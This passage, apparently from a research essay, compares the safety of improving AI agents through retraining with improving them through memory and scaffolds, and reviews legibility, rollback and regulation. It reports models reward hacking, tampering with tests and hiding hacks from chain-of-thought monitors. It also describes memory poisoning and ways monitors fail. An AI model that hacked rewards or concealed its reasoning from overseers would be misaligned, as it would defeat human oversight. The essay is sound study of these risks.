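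The older GPT-4o-mini drifted from its assigned goal over 30 steps, but the newer models, all from 2025, showed almost no drift. Each newer model then took over from GPT-4o-mini after the older model had drifted, with the whole history in its context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash usually continued in the wrong direction. Versions that reasoned before answering did better, but only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

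In another experiment, an agent pursued profit for 15 steps before the researchers rewrote its main instructions to give it the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch, apparently because their earlier actions outweighed the new instruction. The reasoning version of Claude usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models did so reliably. For some models, then, a developer who wants to correct a goal has to change the history of past actions as well as the instructions.

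Some of the drift might come from misunderstanding the instructions. Several models put new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones they already held. When the instructions made it clearer that the budget included existing holdings, GPT-5-mini stopped making this mistake, though most of the others improved little or not at all. A smaller experiment in a simulated emergency room showed that the effect of an inherited history also depended heavily on the setting.

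None of these tests changed the model's weights, so they are good evidence that the goals a frozen model pursues can depend on its records, but they don't show whether retraining would have changed those goals more or less. Menon and colleagues gave the models full transcripts, and a memory that kept only short lessons might pass on either more or less of the drift.

### Why the results don't rank the two routes

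It's tempting to compare the biggest numbers. Shao and colleagues measured three of the changes on RedCode-Gen, so at least the harmful requests were the same:

| Change | Model | Refusals before | Refusals after | Fall in points | Share of refusals lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 31.3% | 0.6% | 30.7 | 98% |
| Memory | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 99.4% | 54.4% | 45.0 | 45% |
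| Memory | Qwen2.5-72B | 46.3% | 11.9% | 34.4 | 74% |
| Workflow | Qwen2.5-72B | 36.3% | 5.6% | 30.7 | 85% |

Memory looks worst if we measure the drop in refusals in percentage points, because the 480-billion-weight model refused most often at the start, but training looks worst if we measure the share of refusals lost. The models also differ greatly in size and earlier safety training, so we can't conclude much about the two routes from either ranking.

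The last two rows come closest to a fair test because they use the same model. Shao and colleagues conclude that workflow changes were more damaging than memory. The attack success rate supports this, rising by 28.7 points with the new workflow and 21.9 with memory. But refusals fell by more points with memory, and the two experiments started from different refusal rates. Both changes are also external, so comparing external changes with retraining would require a third, retrained copy of the same model.

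The gains in ability differed too. SE-Agent's memories raised its score on 50 software bugs from 46 to 60 per cent, a gain of seven bugs. The new workflow raised a score on short programming exercises from 81.6 to 93.3 per cent. Absolute Zero raised the smaller code model's score on one set of programming problems from 19.9 to 31.7 per cent, but on another by only 0.3 points. These gains have no common scale, so they cannot be treated as equal. Comparing systems of equal capability matters most for the attack success rate, which depends on both willingness to comply and skill, as Zhao and colleagues' formatting cases show. Refusal rates are less sensitive to skill, since declining a request requires very little of it.

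The training experiments also give little evidence about how a large developer would retrain a model. Absolute Zero rewards a model for solving puzzles correctly and for inventing puzzles it can learn from, but not for refusing harmful requests. A company can add safety examples to the same training run and test the result before release, and the small repair Shao and colleagues tried suggests this would help. The external changes also lacked safeguards, since no one reviewed what the agents saved. These experiments may therefore not predict which route is safer when developers take such precautions.

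Most of the tests also measure safety at only a few moments, often just before and just after a change. Chen and colleagues point out that such a score can't distinguish a failure that has stopped from one whose cause is still stored and may become active again. They call for tests that follow the agent as it keeps learning.

The most basic problem is that refusing harmful requests is only a proxy for having good goals. A model that writes malicious software after a month of fixing bugs may treat the request as one more programming task, having lost the habit of refusing without gaining any wish to cause harm. A model could also refuse every request on a safety test and still pursue something its developers never intended. The cases with customer ratings come closer to testing goals because they separate what earns a good rating from what helps people, much as the experiment with keys and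 chests separated collecting keys from opening chests. Shao and colleagues used those cases only on agents with memories, so there is no matching figure for a retrained model.

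## Whether external improvements are easier to read and understand

If tests of behavior can't show what an AI is aiming at, people could try reading its aims instead. This seems possible when an agent keeps its goals, plans and lessons in files, whereas nobody can look up a goal in a list of weights. In 2023, soon after programmers began building agents out of language models, several writers argued that readable files and steps made these agents safer than systems that got all their abilities from training. Their arguments rely on different premises, and later experiments have weakened some more than others.

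### Goals and beliefs stored as text

The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini made the most ambitious of these arguments. They use "language agent" to mean a language model plus files that list its beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary sentences. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town where each resident has a written life story and a growing file of memories. Every day, the software gives the model a resident's most important memories and prompts it to write a plan. One resident, Sam Moore, set out to run in a local election and spent the day winning over his neighbors, and anyone who opened his file could have seen why he did so.

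They argue that writing goals in English avoids two familiar failures of training. One team wanted an AI to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one and rewarded it for raising the underside of the red brick, so it learned to flip the brick over. Developers can tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model can distinguish stacking from flipping. Likewise, an agent that has read that keys are for opening chests has no reason to hoard keys the way the AI in Langosco and colleagues' experiment did. People can also read the files to check the agent's goal and how it plans to reach it.

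To estimate how much this matters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini adjusted figures from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who in 2021 broke the risk of losing control of advanced AI into a series of claims. Four claims remain if we assume that people build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). Each probability below assumes that the claims above it are true.

| Claim | Carlsmith | Large reduction | Modest reduction |
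|---|---|---|---|
| AI that reliably avoids seeking power is much harder to build than AI that doesn't but is still attractive to use | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some of the misaligned AI seeks power in very damaging ways | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses control | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| The loss of control is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | About 10% | 0.05% | 1.9% |

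Carlsmith's column gives 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.4 × 0.95 ≈ 0.1. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini lower the first factor "very substantially" because developers can state goals and prohibitions in plain words. They lower the third by as much because people, or even a less capable AI, could read an agent's plans and disable it in time. They lower the second moderately and leave the fourth unchanged. The last two columns are their own illustrations of what "very substantially" might mean. The first of these reduces the risk about 200-fold, and the second reduces it about fivefold. They summarize the reduction as roughly one order of magnitude, which is between the two.

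Both of the large cuts depend on one premise, that an agent's files give its real reasons for acting. If that is false, developers don't know what goal the agent is pursuing, and they can't catch it by reading its plans either. Suppose the most optimistic column is right if the premise holds and Carlsmith's is right if it doesn't. Someone who gives the premise a 50 per cent chance should then put the risk at

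0.5 × 0.05% + 0.5 × 10% ≈ 5%

This only halves Carlsmith's estimate. Reducing it tenfold would require being about 90 per cent sure of the premise. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini say their figures already allow for the chance that developers build AI in some other way, but they give no separate figure for the chance that the text is misleading.

They consider one way it could mislead. The model inside the agent, called GPT-10, might have developed goals of its own. If asked to organize a Valentine's Day party, it could write a plan that secretly served those goals. They think this would be very difficult for two reasons. The model doesn't know that its answers control an agent, and because its weights don't change while the agent runs, it would have to store any long-term plan in the agent's memory, where people could read it.

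The first reason is out of date, since companies now train models to work as agents and usually tell them so. The second is better. A frozen model can't use on Friday what it learned on Monday unless a record survives. But it doesn't need a record of a plan it would come up with again anyway. The bug-fixing agent that alters a test whenever it predicts that the change won't be caught can do so for months without writing the policy down, because the same weights make the same choice each time. Memory files therefore show what an agent has learned much better than what it was already inclined to do.

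External improvement still has one advantage. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini suggest that the safest path may be to give agents longer memories and better ways to act while leaving the underlying model alone. Most of what the agent gained would then be in files, and the unreadable part of the system would not grow.

### Small steps and explicit goals

Christiano claims that, at a fixed level of capability, people are safer relying on language-model agents than on larger models. His reasons don't depend on the files being complete and accurate. An agent built from small steps takes actions that the model predicts a person would approve of, so it would tend to avoid an unacceptable step even if that step helped with the task. Splitting a task into parts that people understand also gives them more places to check the work and intervene. And if the scaffold supplies more of the ability, a weaker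 model can do the job. Christiano thought a weaker model was less likely to be deceptively aligned, which means behaving well in training only because this serves some other goal.

The last reason holds even if a model's private thinking never appears in the text, because a less capable model can do less with that thinking. But the claim covers only agents whose steps and connections people designed. He expected that training the whole system would produce something much harder to inspect.

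The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt made a similar distinction in 2023 by asking where an agent's pursuit of goals comes from. A model may be imitating a goal-directed character from its training text, which he considered a minor concern. Developers may have trained it on whether it gets results, which selects for some goal that produces those results, though they may not know what that goal is. Or the scaffold may state the goal in a sentence, ask the model for a plan, and pass each part of the plan to a separate call. In that last case, people can read the agent's deliberate thinking and change its goal by editing the sentence.

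Cotton-Barratt noted that this access lets people read the agent's thoughts but not the process that produces them. He also worried about combining the two sources, because an agent that got its goals from training might have a reason to misstate its thoughts in the scaffold. Most agents now in use do combine them. Write access is also less useful when people don't control who has it. People could easily read and edit the personality file of the agent that attacked Shambaugh, but the agent could edit it too.

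### Habryka's objection

Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied to Christiano that agents would stop working in readable steps. He thought that training models to give short, pleasing answers was already moving their planning inside the network. He expected developers who wanted the best agents to train them end to end, rewarding the whole system for results on complicated tasks and letting it find its own methods. He expected the resulting agents to be hard to audit, and he predicted that as models improved, their written reasoning would reflect their real reasoning less and less. Christiano disagreed, guessing that end-to-end training would make at most a marginal difference. He offered to bet that models would gain more and more from thinking in writing and from using tools.

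Each was partly right. Today's reasoning models write out a long chain of thought before they answer, and this makes them perform much better. But developers produce this ability with reinforcement learning, which rewards good results without specifying how the model should reach them. Christiano had also thought that agents might become as useful as people before any serious reward hacking (earning a reward through an unintended shortcut) occurred. But *CoT Monitoring*, a paper OpenAI published in March 2025, already described how to catch reasoning models doing this in coding tasks.

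None of this refutes his claim about fixed capability, because that claim was about agents made of steps that people designed, and companies mostly built something else.

Cotton-Barratt conceded that scaffolds could also become hard to understand. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has argued that general methods using more computing power keep overtaking systems with human knowledge built in, a pattern he calls the bitter lesson. If a program tries thousands of scaffolds on one set of tasks and keeps the highest-scoring one, it may select a scaffold whose parts work toward a goal that appears in none of their messages. Cotton-Barratt accepted choosing between scaffolds by testing them on a wide variety of tasks, but he was wary of long searches on a narrow set. He also suggested restricting the search to designs that people can follow, even if they perform somewhat worse.

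The Darwin Gödel Machine's code stayed readable enough for the researchers to catch a cheating variant, which is mildly encouraging. But the search ran for only 80 rounds, and the score didn't reward clear code, so a longer search might produce code that is harder to read.

### Why models think in writing

An AI's written reasoning is the best-studied case of people trying to learn about an AI from what it writes, and the same problems apply to plans and memories. Unlike notes and tools, written reasoning usually disappears when a task ends, so it isn't an external artifact in the same sense.

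*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why such reasoning might be informative. A model may tend to write out its reasoning even when it doesn't have to, and on hard tasks it may have to. The
second reason depends on how transformers work, the design behind nearly all leading language models. A transformer produces each piece of text by passing information up through a fixed stack of layers. Information can get back to the lower layers only through text the model has already written, which it reads again. A chain of reasoning with too many steps for one pass therefore has to go through the text.

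This argument applies even more strongly to memory, since a frozen model has no other way to carry a lesson from one task to the next. But the information could be in a form that people don't recognize. The argument also doesn't cover short thoughts, such as a decision to tamper with a test, which may take one step even if repairing the program takes a hundred.

Korbak and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, warned that readable reasoning might not last. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning clear. Rewarding the reasoning itself could be worse, because the model might learn to write reasoning that scores well instead of reasoning that shows what it is doing. New designs might also let models reason at length without writing anything.

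*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) is an early test of a new design, the text-diffusion model, which refines many words at once instead of writing them strictly in order. It compares such a model with Gemma, its ordinary counterpart, and finds that their reasoning is about equally informative to a monitor. This was true even though the diffusion model's chains of thought were shorter, and longer ones are usually easier to monitor. However, the model never misbehaved on one of the three types of test, so the monitor had no misbehavior to detect there.

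### When training separates the words from the behavior

In this research, a monitor is usually a second language model that reads the first one's reasoning and flags anything suspicious. *CoT Monitoring* found this far more effective in some cases than watching only an agent's actions and outputs. The monitor could be the weaker model, as when GPT-4o checked o3-mini. This supports Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's hope that less capable AI could read the plans of more capable AI.

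Penalizing the model whenever the monitor finds something may lead it to leave more of its hacks unmentioned. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run, not part of any production model, that put direct pressure on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, words connected with hacking became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions that suggest hacking became 26 per cent more common. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 per cent to 36.4 per cent.

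If the total number of hacks grew by 26 per cent, in line with the features of the solutions, these figures imply that silent hacks roughly quadrupled. For every 100 hacks at the start, about 11 of them silent, there would be 126 at the end, about 46 of them silent. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the scoring, the model went on mentioning hacks about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning probably caused the increase in silent hacks. The model need not have been trying to hide anything. Training may have penalised certain words, and dropping them may have been easier than giving up shortcuts that were still rewarded.

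Developers can avoid this pressure by never scoring the reasoning, but Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, found that a flawed reward for the answer is enough to cause trouble. They trained pairs of models from the same starting point, one with a correct reward and one with a flawed reward. There were three tasks:

- The instructions set a word limit, and the flawed reward paid only for exceeding it.
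- The model scored two answers that people had rated as equally good, and the flawed reward favored whichever came from a Gemini model over one from Claude.
- The model wrote a program, and the flawed reward paid only if it passed some of the tests and failed others.

By the end of training, the models with flawed rewards hacked in 87 per cent of cases on average, compared with 5 per cent for the others. The monitor flagged only 18 per cent of the hacks. On the first task, some answers were three times the permitted length, even though the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit.

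This result overstates how helpless a developer would be, because the monitor saw the task and the reasoning but not the answer. A developer with the answer could count its words. The biased judge is more worrying, because a single verdict for Gemini looks reasonable and the pattern appears only across many verdicts.

The result also weakens a reply that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini gave in 2023. They knew of research in which a leading prompt suggested an answer and models justified it without mentioning the suggestion. They answered that language agents wouldn't receive such prompts, and that GPT-4 didn't make the same mistake when they tried it. Yan and Hewitt gave both models in each pair identical prompts, and the bias came entirely from training.

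Some of the damage can be repaired. Yan and Hewitt had a language model examine outputs and rewards from the training run, guess what the reward favored, and add its guess to the prompt. Models trained this way mentioned the flawed reward much more often, and one wrote that it needed to produce a buggy solution. Scores for how well a monitor could perform rose by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) reports that further training can largely restore readable reasoning in models that have lost it, including models whose developers had trained them against a monitor. The same training can also improve readability in models that had not lost any.

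But developers have to notice the problem before they can repair it. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its own reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the test for this ability didn't exist yet.

In all of these experiments, a change to the weights separated what the model wrote from what it did. A model that improves only by adding notes and tools keeps whatever link its earlier training left between its writing and its behavior. A developer who has measured that link once has some reason to expect it to hold, although a new scaffold could weaken it by, for example, asking for shorter notes. If the model is trained further, the developer has to measure the link again after each round. This seems to be the strongest argument from legibility for external improvement, and it differs from Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's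 because it doesn't assume that the text was trustworthy to begin with.

### Readable and understood

Suppose the bug-fixing agent's date library treats every fourth year as a leap year. The rule is correct for dates from March 1900 to February 2100, because 2000 was a leap year, but it fails on 1 March 2100, because 2100 won't be one. Tests on ordinary business dates would all pass. An engineer could see the error at once if the rule were in a line of code, but if a model had learned it through fine-tuning, the engineer could find the error only by thinking to ask about 2100.

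If the agent instead spreads the rule across 40,000 lines, mixed with special cases for speed, every line is still readable, but nobody is likely to spot the error, and the engineer has to go back to testing. The code's advantage over weights depended on someone understanding what it did as a whole. A careless reader can miss a flaw even in a short program, as when the agents in Shao and colleagues' experiments reused flawed tools they had written themselves.

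Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini mention a move by AlphaGo that observers could see but whose purpose they didn't understand. In one of the program's matches against a leading human player of the board game Go, expert commentators took its 37th move for a mistake, but it turned out to be pivotal.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes legibility, whether a person can follow the text, from coverage, whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the result. AlphaGo's move had no coverage because it came without reasons. The models in Yan and Hewitt's length task wrote clear sentences but left out what was driving the answer. A correct proof a million lines long has complete coverage, but no one can follow it from beginning to end.

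In 2016, three computer scientists used a computer-generated proof of about 200 terabytes to settle a question about coloring whole numbers. A program can check every step of a proof like this, so mathematicians can rely on the result without anyone having read the argument. People still have to read the statement being proved, because the program confirms that the steps lead to that statement but not that the statement means what people intended.

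For a theorem, this may be all the understanding that safety requires, because a theorem, unlike a program, doesn't do anything. A checker can confirm that the date library meets its specification, but if the specification covers only dates before 2100, the error remains. For an agent's workflow, the specification would have to list everything the agent must not do, and writing that list is close to the original problem of stating the agent's goals. People could check a new scientific theory's predictions one at a time without understanding why they came true, and they would then have little idea what else the theory made possible, including new weapons.

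Checking an argument is also harder than checking an answer. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) uses difficult physics questions to test whether a monitor can tell that a written argument fails, regardless of how acceptable its conclusion looks. An overseer who only compares conclusions would approve a bad argument that happened to reach the right answer, and the same argument might give a wrong answer on the next problem.

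These problems get worse as the notes grow. At two minutes a page, one person would need more than eight working weeks to read ten thousand pages, and the agent could write many more in that time. People will probably have other models read most of the notes, which means relying on those models' weights as well as the agent's. Cotton-Barratt suggested a chain of such readers, in which a slightly less capable AI checks each one until the last is simple enough for people to follow, but nobody has shown that people at the end of such a chain would understand the original notes.

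### Reading the weights

Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network is doing from the numbers inside it. One obstacle is superposition, in which a single node helps represent unrelated things. A node might respond to both dogs and cars, which causes the model few problems as long as the two seldom appear together. But a researcher who sees that the node is active can't tell from that alone which one the model is representing.

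Comparing versions reveals much less about changes to weights than about changes to files. When an agent edits its notes, ordinary software can list the sentences the agent added and removed. The same comparison after fine-tuning produces a list of numbers, perhaps billions of them, each slightly larger or smaller than before. The list doesn't show which changes taught the model about time zones and which made it more likely to tamper with tests.

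Researchers can learn some things about a network without reading all of it. A probe is a small program that learns to recognize from a model's internal activity whether the model is about to do a particular thing. Li and colleagues used internal activity to predict which questions would bring out bad behavior after training. But someone has to decide what to look for, and a probe for dishonesty won't detect an unrelated trait, such as a liking for bent metal. In 2025, Korbak and colleagues called progress in interpretability promising, but they thought that reliable, practical tools for overseeing agents would require further breakthroughs.

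It is much easier to find out what an agent has learned from text than from weights, at least while there is little enough text to understand. It is less clear which is better for finding out why an agent acts as it does. Written reasoning can leave out the real cause, as it did in Yan and Hewitt's experiments, whereas the cause must be somewhere in the network's activity, even if nobody can yet find it. Korbak and colleagues suggest using each method to check the other, for instance by testing whether the words that a monitor treats as important also stand out when researchers look inside the model. External improvement doesn't remove the need for this work, because a neural network still reads the files and decides what to do with them.

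## Testing, reversing and regulating each kind of change

If people can't tell what a change will do by reading it, they can still test the changed agent before relying on it and undo the change if something goes wrong. Weight changes are easier to test and undo, though partly because of how companies release models today.

### When the tests take place

A retrained model is a distinct version, so its developers can finish training, spend a month on safety tests and then give every customer exactly the weights they tested. An agent's notes can take effect before anyone tests them. If the bug-fixing agent writes down a lesson in the morning, the lesson can shape a repair that afternoon. The notes also differ between customers, so a thousand companies that use the agent with the same weights will have a thousand different memories within weeks.

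Developers could close this gap by freezing the agent's notes between releases and testing them together with the model. The agent would then miss whatever it would have learned between releases. Continual training would also close the gap, but by making the weights change faster than developers could test them. If a company trained its model every night and its safety tests took two weeks, the version in use would always be about fourteen updates ahead of the last one tested.

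Even a frozen memory is hard to test, because a bad note does nothing until a task retrieves it. Suppose that one task in 500 retrieves a harmful note, and developers run 200 test tasks. The chance that at least one of them retrieves the note is

1 − (499/500)²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

The tests would miss it two times out of three. The same 200 tasks would probably expose training that made the model generally more willing to do harm, but not training that planted a rare trigger.

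Chen and colleagues propose running a fixed set of safety questions with and without each update before making it permanent. To catch slow changes, they would also compare the current agent with the original one:

BD_t = d(b(A₀), b(A_t))

BD stands for boundary drift, A₀ is the original agent, and A_t is the agent after t updates. The list of an agent's decisions on the fixed questions is b, and d is a measure of how much two lists differ, which testers choose in advance. Suppose there are 100 questions, and developers accept any update that changes no more than two decisions. Thirty updates could each pass and together change 60 decisions, which a comparison with the original agent would reveal. The measure works for changes to either weights or files, but it shows only how much the agent has changed, not whether it has become more dangerous. Chen and colleagues propose the measure but report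 no results.

### Undoing a change

A developer who keeps a copy of the old weights can restore them exactly, but the restored model also loses the useful skills from the later training. Removing only the harmful behavior is less reliable, since Chen and colleagues warn that it may return when someone words a request differently or trains the model further.

A saved copy also doesn't help with weights that have left the developer's control. Once a company publishes a model, other people can go on running it, so published weights are as hard to recall as a published theorem. Restoring the weights also doesn't remove the notes the faulty model wrote while in use, and the restored model will read them as if they were its own.

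Deleting one bad note is more precise, but the deletion may not last. Here is an invented case:

1. On Monday, the bug-fixing agent notes that all the company's dates are in Greenwich time. In fact, the billing system uses New York time.
2. On Friday, a program that condenses the week's notes copies the claim into a summary.
3. The agent writes a date-conversion tool based on the summary, and another agent, which handles invoices, copies the tool.
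4. An engineer finds Monday's note and deletes it.
5. The following week, the agent reads the summary, sees that its notes say nothing about time zones, and adds the claim again.

The engineer deleted the right note, but a week later the error was back, and the invoicing agent had never lost it.

Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026), in *AfterDeleteBench*, tested whether an agent with fixed weights would reveal deleted information that survived in a summary. They showed the agent a made-up secret code, let the software summarize the agent's records, and deleted the record that contained the code but kept the summary. When asked once for the code, Qwen2.5-7B gave it correctly in about two-thirds of cases. Matched agents that had never seen the code never produced it. The summary copied the records word for word, so the code was certain to survive, and the experiment measured only whether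 the model would reveal it. In another test, no complete copy survived, but separate records held parts of the code and a public rule explained how to combine them. Three models rebuilt the code in 62 to 99 per cent of cases.

Information can also survive without a summary, because people often mention the same fact in several conversations. *MemCut* (2026) tested 456 facts in three memory systems. After the software deleted the user's disclosure of a fact, the assistants answered fewer questions about it correctly, but 85 to 99 per cent of the facts were still recoverable from the remaining records. When a language model chose further records to delete, 39 to 76 per cent of the facts were still recoverable. An agent in the middle of a task can keep copies in even more places. *Forgetting Without Restarting* (2026) reports experiments in which deleting the stored record changed nothing, because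 its content survived in the agent's answer, summary, plan and cache.

Those experiments concerned information that someone wanted to remove. In *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) studied memories that were wrong, such as an outdated preference or a record about a different user. They built 150 cases in shopping, travel and customer support in which a faulty memory had already led to a wrong answer. They compared ways of repairing the damage and asked the repaired agents the same question again. The fourth column below combines the results in the second and third.

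| Repair | Correct answer after repair | Of those, wrong when asked again | Correct both times | Good memories kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every memory the agent had retrieved | 34.0% | 43.1% | 19% | 78.9% |
| Clear the whole memory | 40.7% | 19.7% | 33% | 0% |
| Let a language model judge what to repair | 77.3% | 12.1% | 68% | 100% |
| Trace what depended on the faulty memory and redo those steps | 85.3% | 26.6% | 63% | 100% |
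| Trace the same dependencies but redo about three-quarters of all steps | 84.0% | 7.1% | 78% | 100% |

Clearing the memory removed every error in it but usually didn't produce a correct answer, presumably because many tasks needed the good memories. Tracing dependencies gave the most correct answers at first, but fewer of its repairs lasted than those of the language-model judge. Redoing most of the work gave the best lasting result but took 24 model calls per case instead of about six. Every method also started with the faulty memories already identified, and finding them may be the hardest part in practice. None of these repairs can undo actions the agent has already taken, such as sending a payment.

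Chen and colleagues found little other evidence that such repairs work. Of the 12 groups of benchmarks they compared, ten directly tested whether unsafe behavior appeared. None directly tested whether a rollback had restored a safe state or whether a deletion was complete, though a few offered partial evidence. This is partly because one successful attack is enough to show that a system is vulnerable, but to show that it has recovered, a developer has to check every place where the bad information could become active again. A claim of recovery can therefore cover only the copies that someone has found. The benchmarks on fine-tuning also lacked rollback tests, but this matters less, because restoring a saved set of weights doesn't depend on finding every copy of an error.

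### Checking external changes before they spread

Keeping a bad note out of memory is usually easier than finding everything the agent later made from it. Recording who said what is a useful check. When an agent summarizes a conversation, the summary may omit that a suggestion came from a stranger, and the agent may later treat it as an order from its user. Chen and colleagues' AuthMem-Bench tests for this failure. In one setup, the software labeled each memory with the authority of its source and checked the label before the agent acted. Unauthorized actions fell from 16.9 per cent to zero over 350 pairs of cases, and the agent completed about as many permitted tasks as before. Mentioning the source in the text of the note also helped, but didn't prevent every prohibited action.

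Developers can also require evidence from several sources before an agent turns an experience into a permanent skill. Chen and colleagues report a small experiment in which an attacker supplied three of the 30 records from which an agent learned. All 25 poisoned skills got through without this rule, and none did with it. However, a group of attackers could defeat the rule by posing as independent sources.

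A check can also come too late. In another study in the survey, automatic reviewers classified a proposed action as high-risk but approved it anyway, because the software had already presented the attacker's text to them as the user's own wish.

Tools need a different kind of review because a program can be dangerous even if its source is trustworthy. *Cumulative and Audited Guardrail Tool Evolution for LLM Agent Safety* describes a system that writes small programs to check whether another agent's plans are safe. On average, more than 20 per cent of these programs contained security flaws. The system therefore runs each new program in an isolated container, and a separate auditor checks it for ten common types of flaw before it can enter the shared library. If the auditor finds a flaw, the system tries to repair the program.

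For programming tasks with a DeepSeek model, the audit reduced the share of flawed tools from 44.78 to 8.20 per cent. For financial tasks with GPT-4o, the share fell from 15.89 to 1.87 per cent. At 8.20 per cent, a library of 100 tools would still contain about eight flawed ones, and other agents might reuse them many times. A language model judged which tools were flawed, and it may have missed some of the same flaws as the auditor. The auditor looked for insecure code, not for tools that work perfectly but serve a bad goal.

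Provenance records make later repairs easier because they show where each item came from and what the agent made from it. In Saleh and colleagues' tests, deleting or rebuilding every summary that drew on the secret record reduced recovery of the secret to zero. But their software had a complete record of those summaries, and a real agent might not. *memorywire* (2026) reports that provenance and rollback worked better than scanning memories for suspicious content. The scan scored 0.036 on a scale where both doing nothing and erasing everything score zero, because a plausible false claim doesn't look like an attack.

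Neither records nor scans solved the hardest case, a harmful instruction inside an otherwise true and useful memory. Automatic methods either left the instruction in place or destroyed the useful part with it, so *memorywire* sets such memories aside for a person to review. Repairs may often destroy useful memories. In *MemSecBench* (2026), they removed the harmful content in 86.3 per cent of successfully poisoned cases, but they also preserved the good memories in only 56.1 per cent.

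### What the rules attach to

A company can adopt these checks voluntarily, but most legal duties apply to models. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that laws on advanced AI are largely based on the assumption that greater capability comes from larger pretraining runs, even though companies were already turning to other methods.

In 2023, Davidson and colleagues reviewed ways to improve a model after its initial training, in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. They expressed each improvement as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times more training compute would have produced the same result. Most of the gains were more than fivefold, and some were more than twentyfold. Each figure applies to the particular benchmarks that the method improved. Some of the methods involved fine-tuning, so not all of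 the figures measure external improvement.

More recent experiments better isolate the effect of external changes, since the Darwin Gödel Machine and the assistants that Das and colleagues tested both improved through such changes alone. But neither team expressed its gain as an equivalent increase in training compute, so these results don't show whether Davidson and colleagues' figures still hold.

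Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities, and so to pose systemic risk, if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic), though this presumption can be challenged. Suppose a company trains a model with 4 × 10²⁴ operations, then builds a scaffold with a fivefold compute-equivalent gain. On tasks where the scaffold helps, the agent performs like a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, twice the threshold. But the scaffold doesn't add to the training compute, so the model stays below the threshold.

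A similar gap exists when one company modifies another's model. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the second company takes on a provider's duties only if its modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. A summary by the law firm Slaughter and May, *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*, explains that this figure is a guide to whether the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk have changed significantly. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 10²⁵ operations. Davidson and colleagues found that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent of the original training, so this threshold misses most weight changes as well as every scaffold.

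Other parts of the AI Act could cover a better scaffold. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold, and the criteria include the model's autonomy and the tools it has access to. But someone has to notice the gain and act on it. The Act also regulates whole AI systems in sensitive uses such as hiring, where a change to the surrounding software could matter legally. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) notes that the law won't take full effect until 2028, but the rules on general-purpose models are already enforceable. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release, restrict access to them and fine their providers.

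California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations and counts later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total. Developers must publish a report when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. A new scaffold doesn't modify the model, so a developer could reasonably conclude that it doesn't require a new report. Other duties in the law depend less on whether the model has changed. Developers must report critical safety incidents, and the largest must also summarize for the state their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An agent that became dangerous through better tools could fall under either duty, although developers report incidents only after they happen.

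Newer proposals have the same division. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for US legislation. Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wants companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or start using one internally. A much better scaffold around a model already in use would trigger neither assessment. He also wants independent evaluators to work inside AI companies with roughly the access of an employee. They could examine a new scaffold even if no new model came with it.

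OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support such limits as part of a wider set of measures. They note Pachocki's own caveat that perplexity doesn't capture advances outside pretraining.

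### A brake on pretraining

In November 2026, Anthropic slowed improvement through weight changes by delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

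The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect on the arrival of dangerous capabilities. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) reports a median delay of two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. On that estimate, each day of delay in pretraining delays dangerous capabilities by one to two hours.

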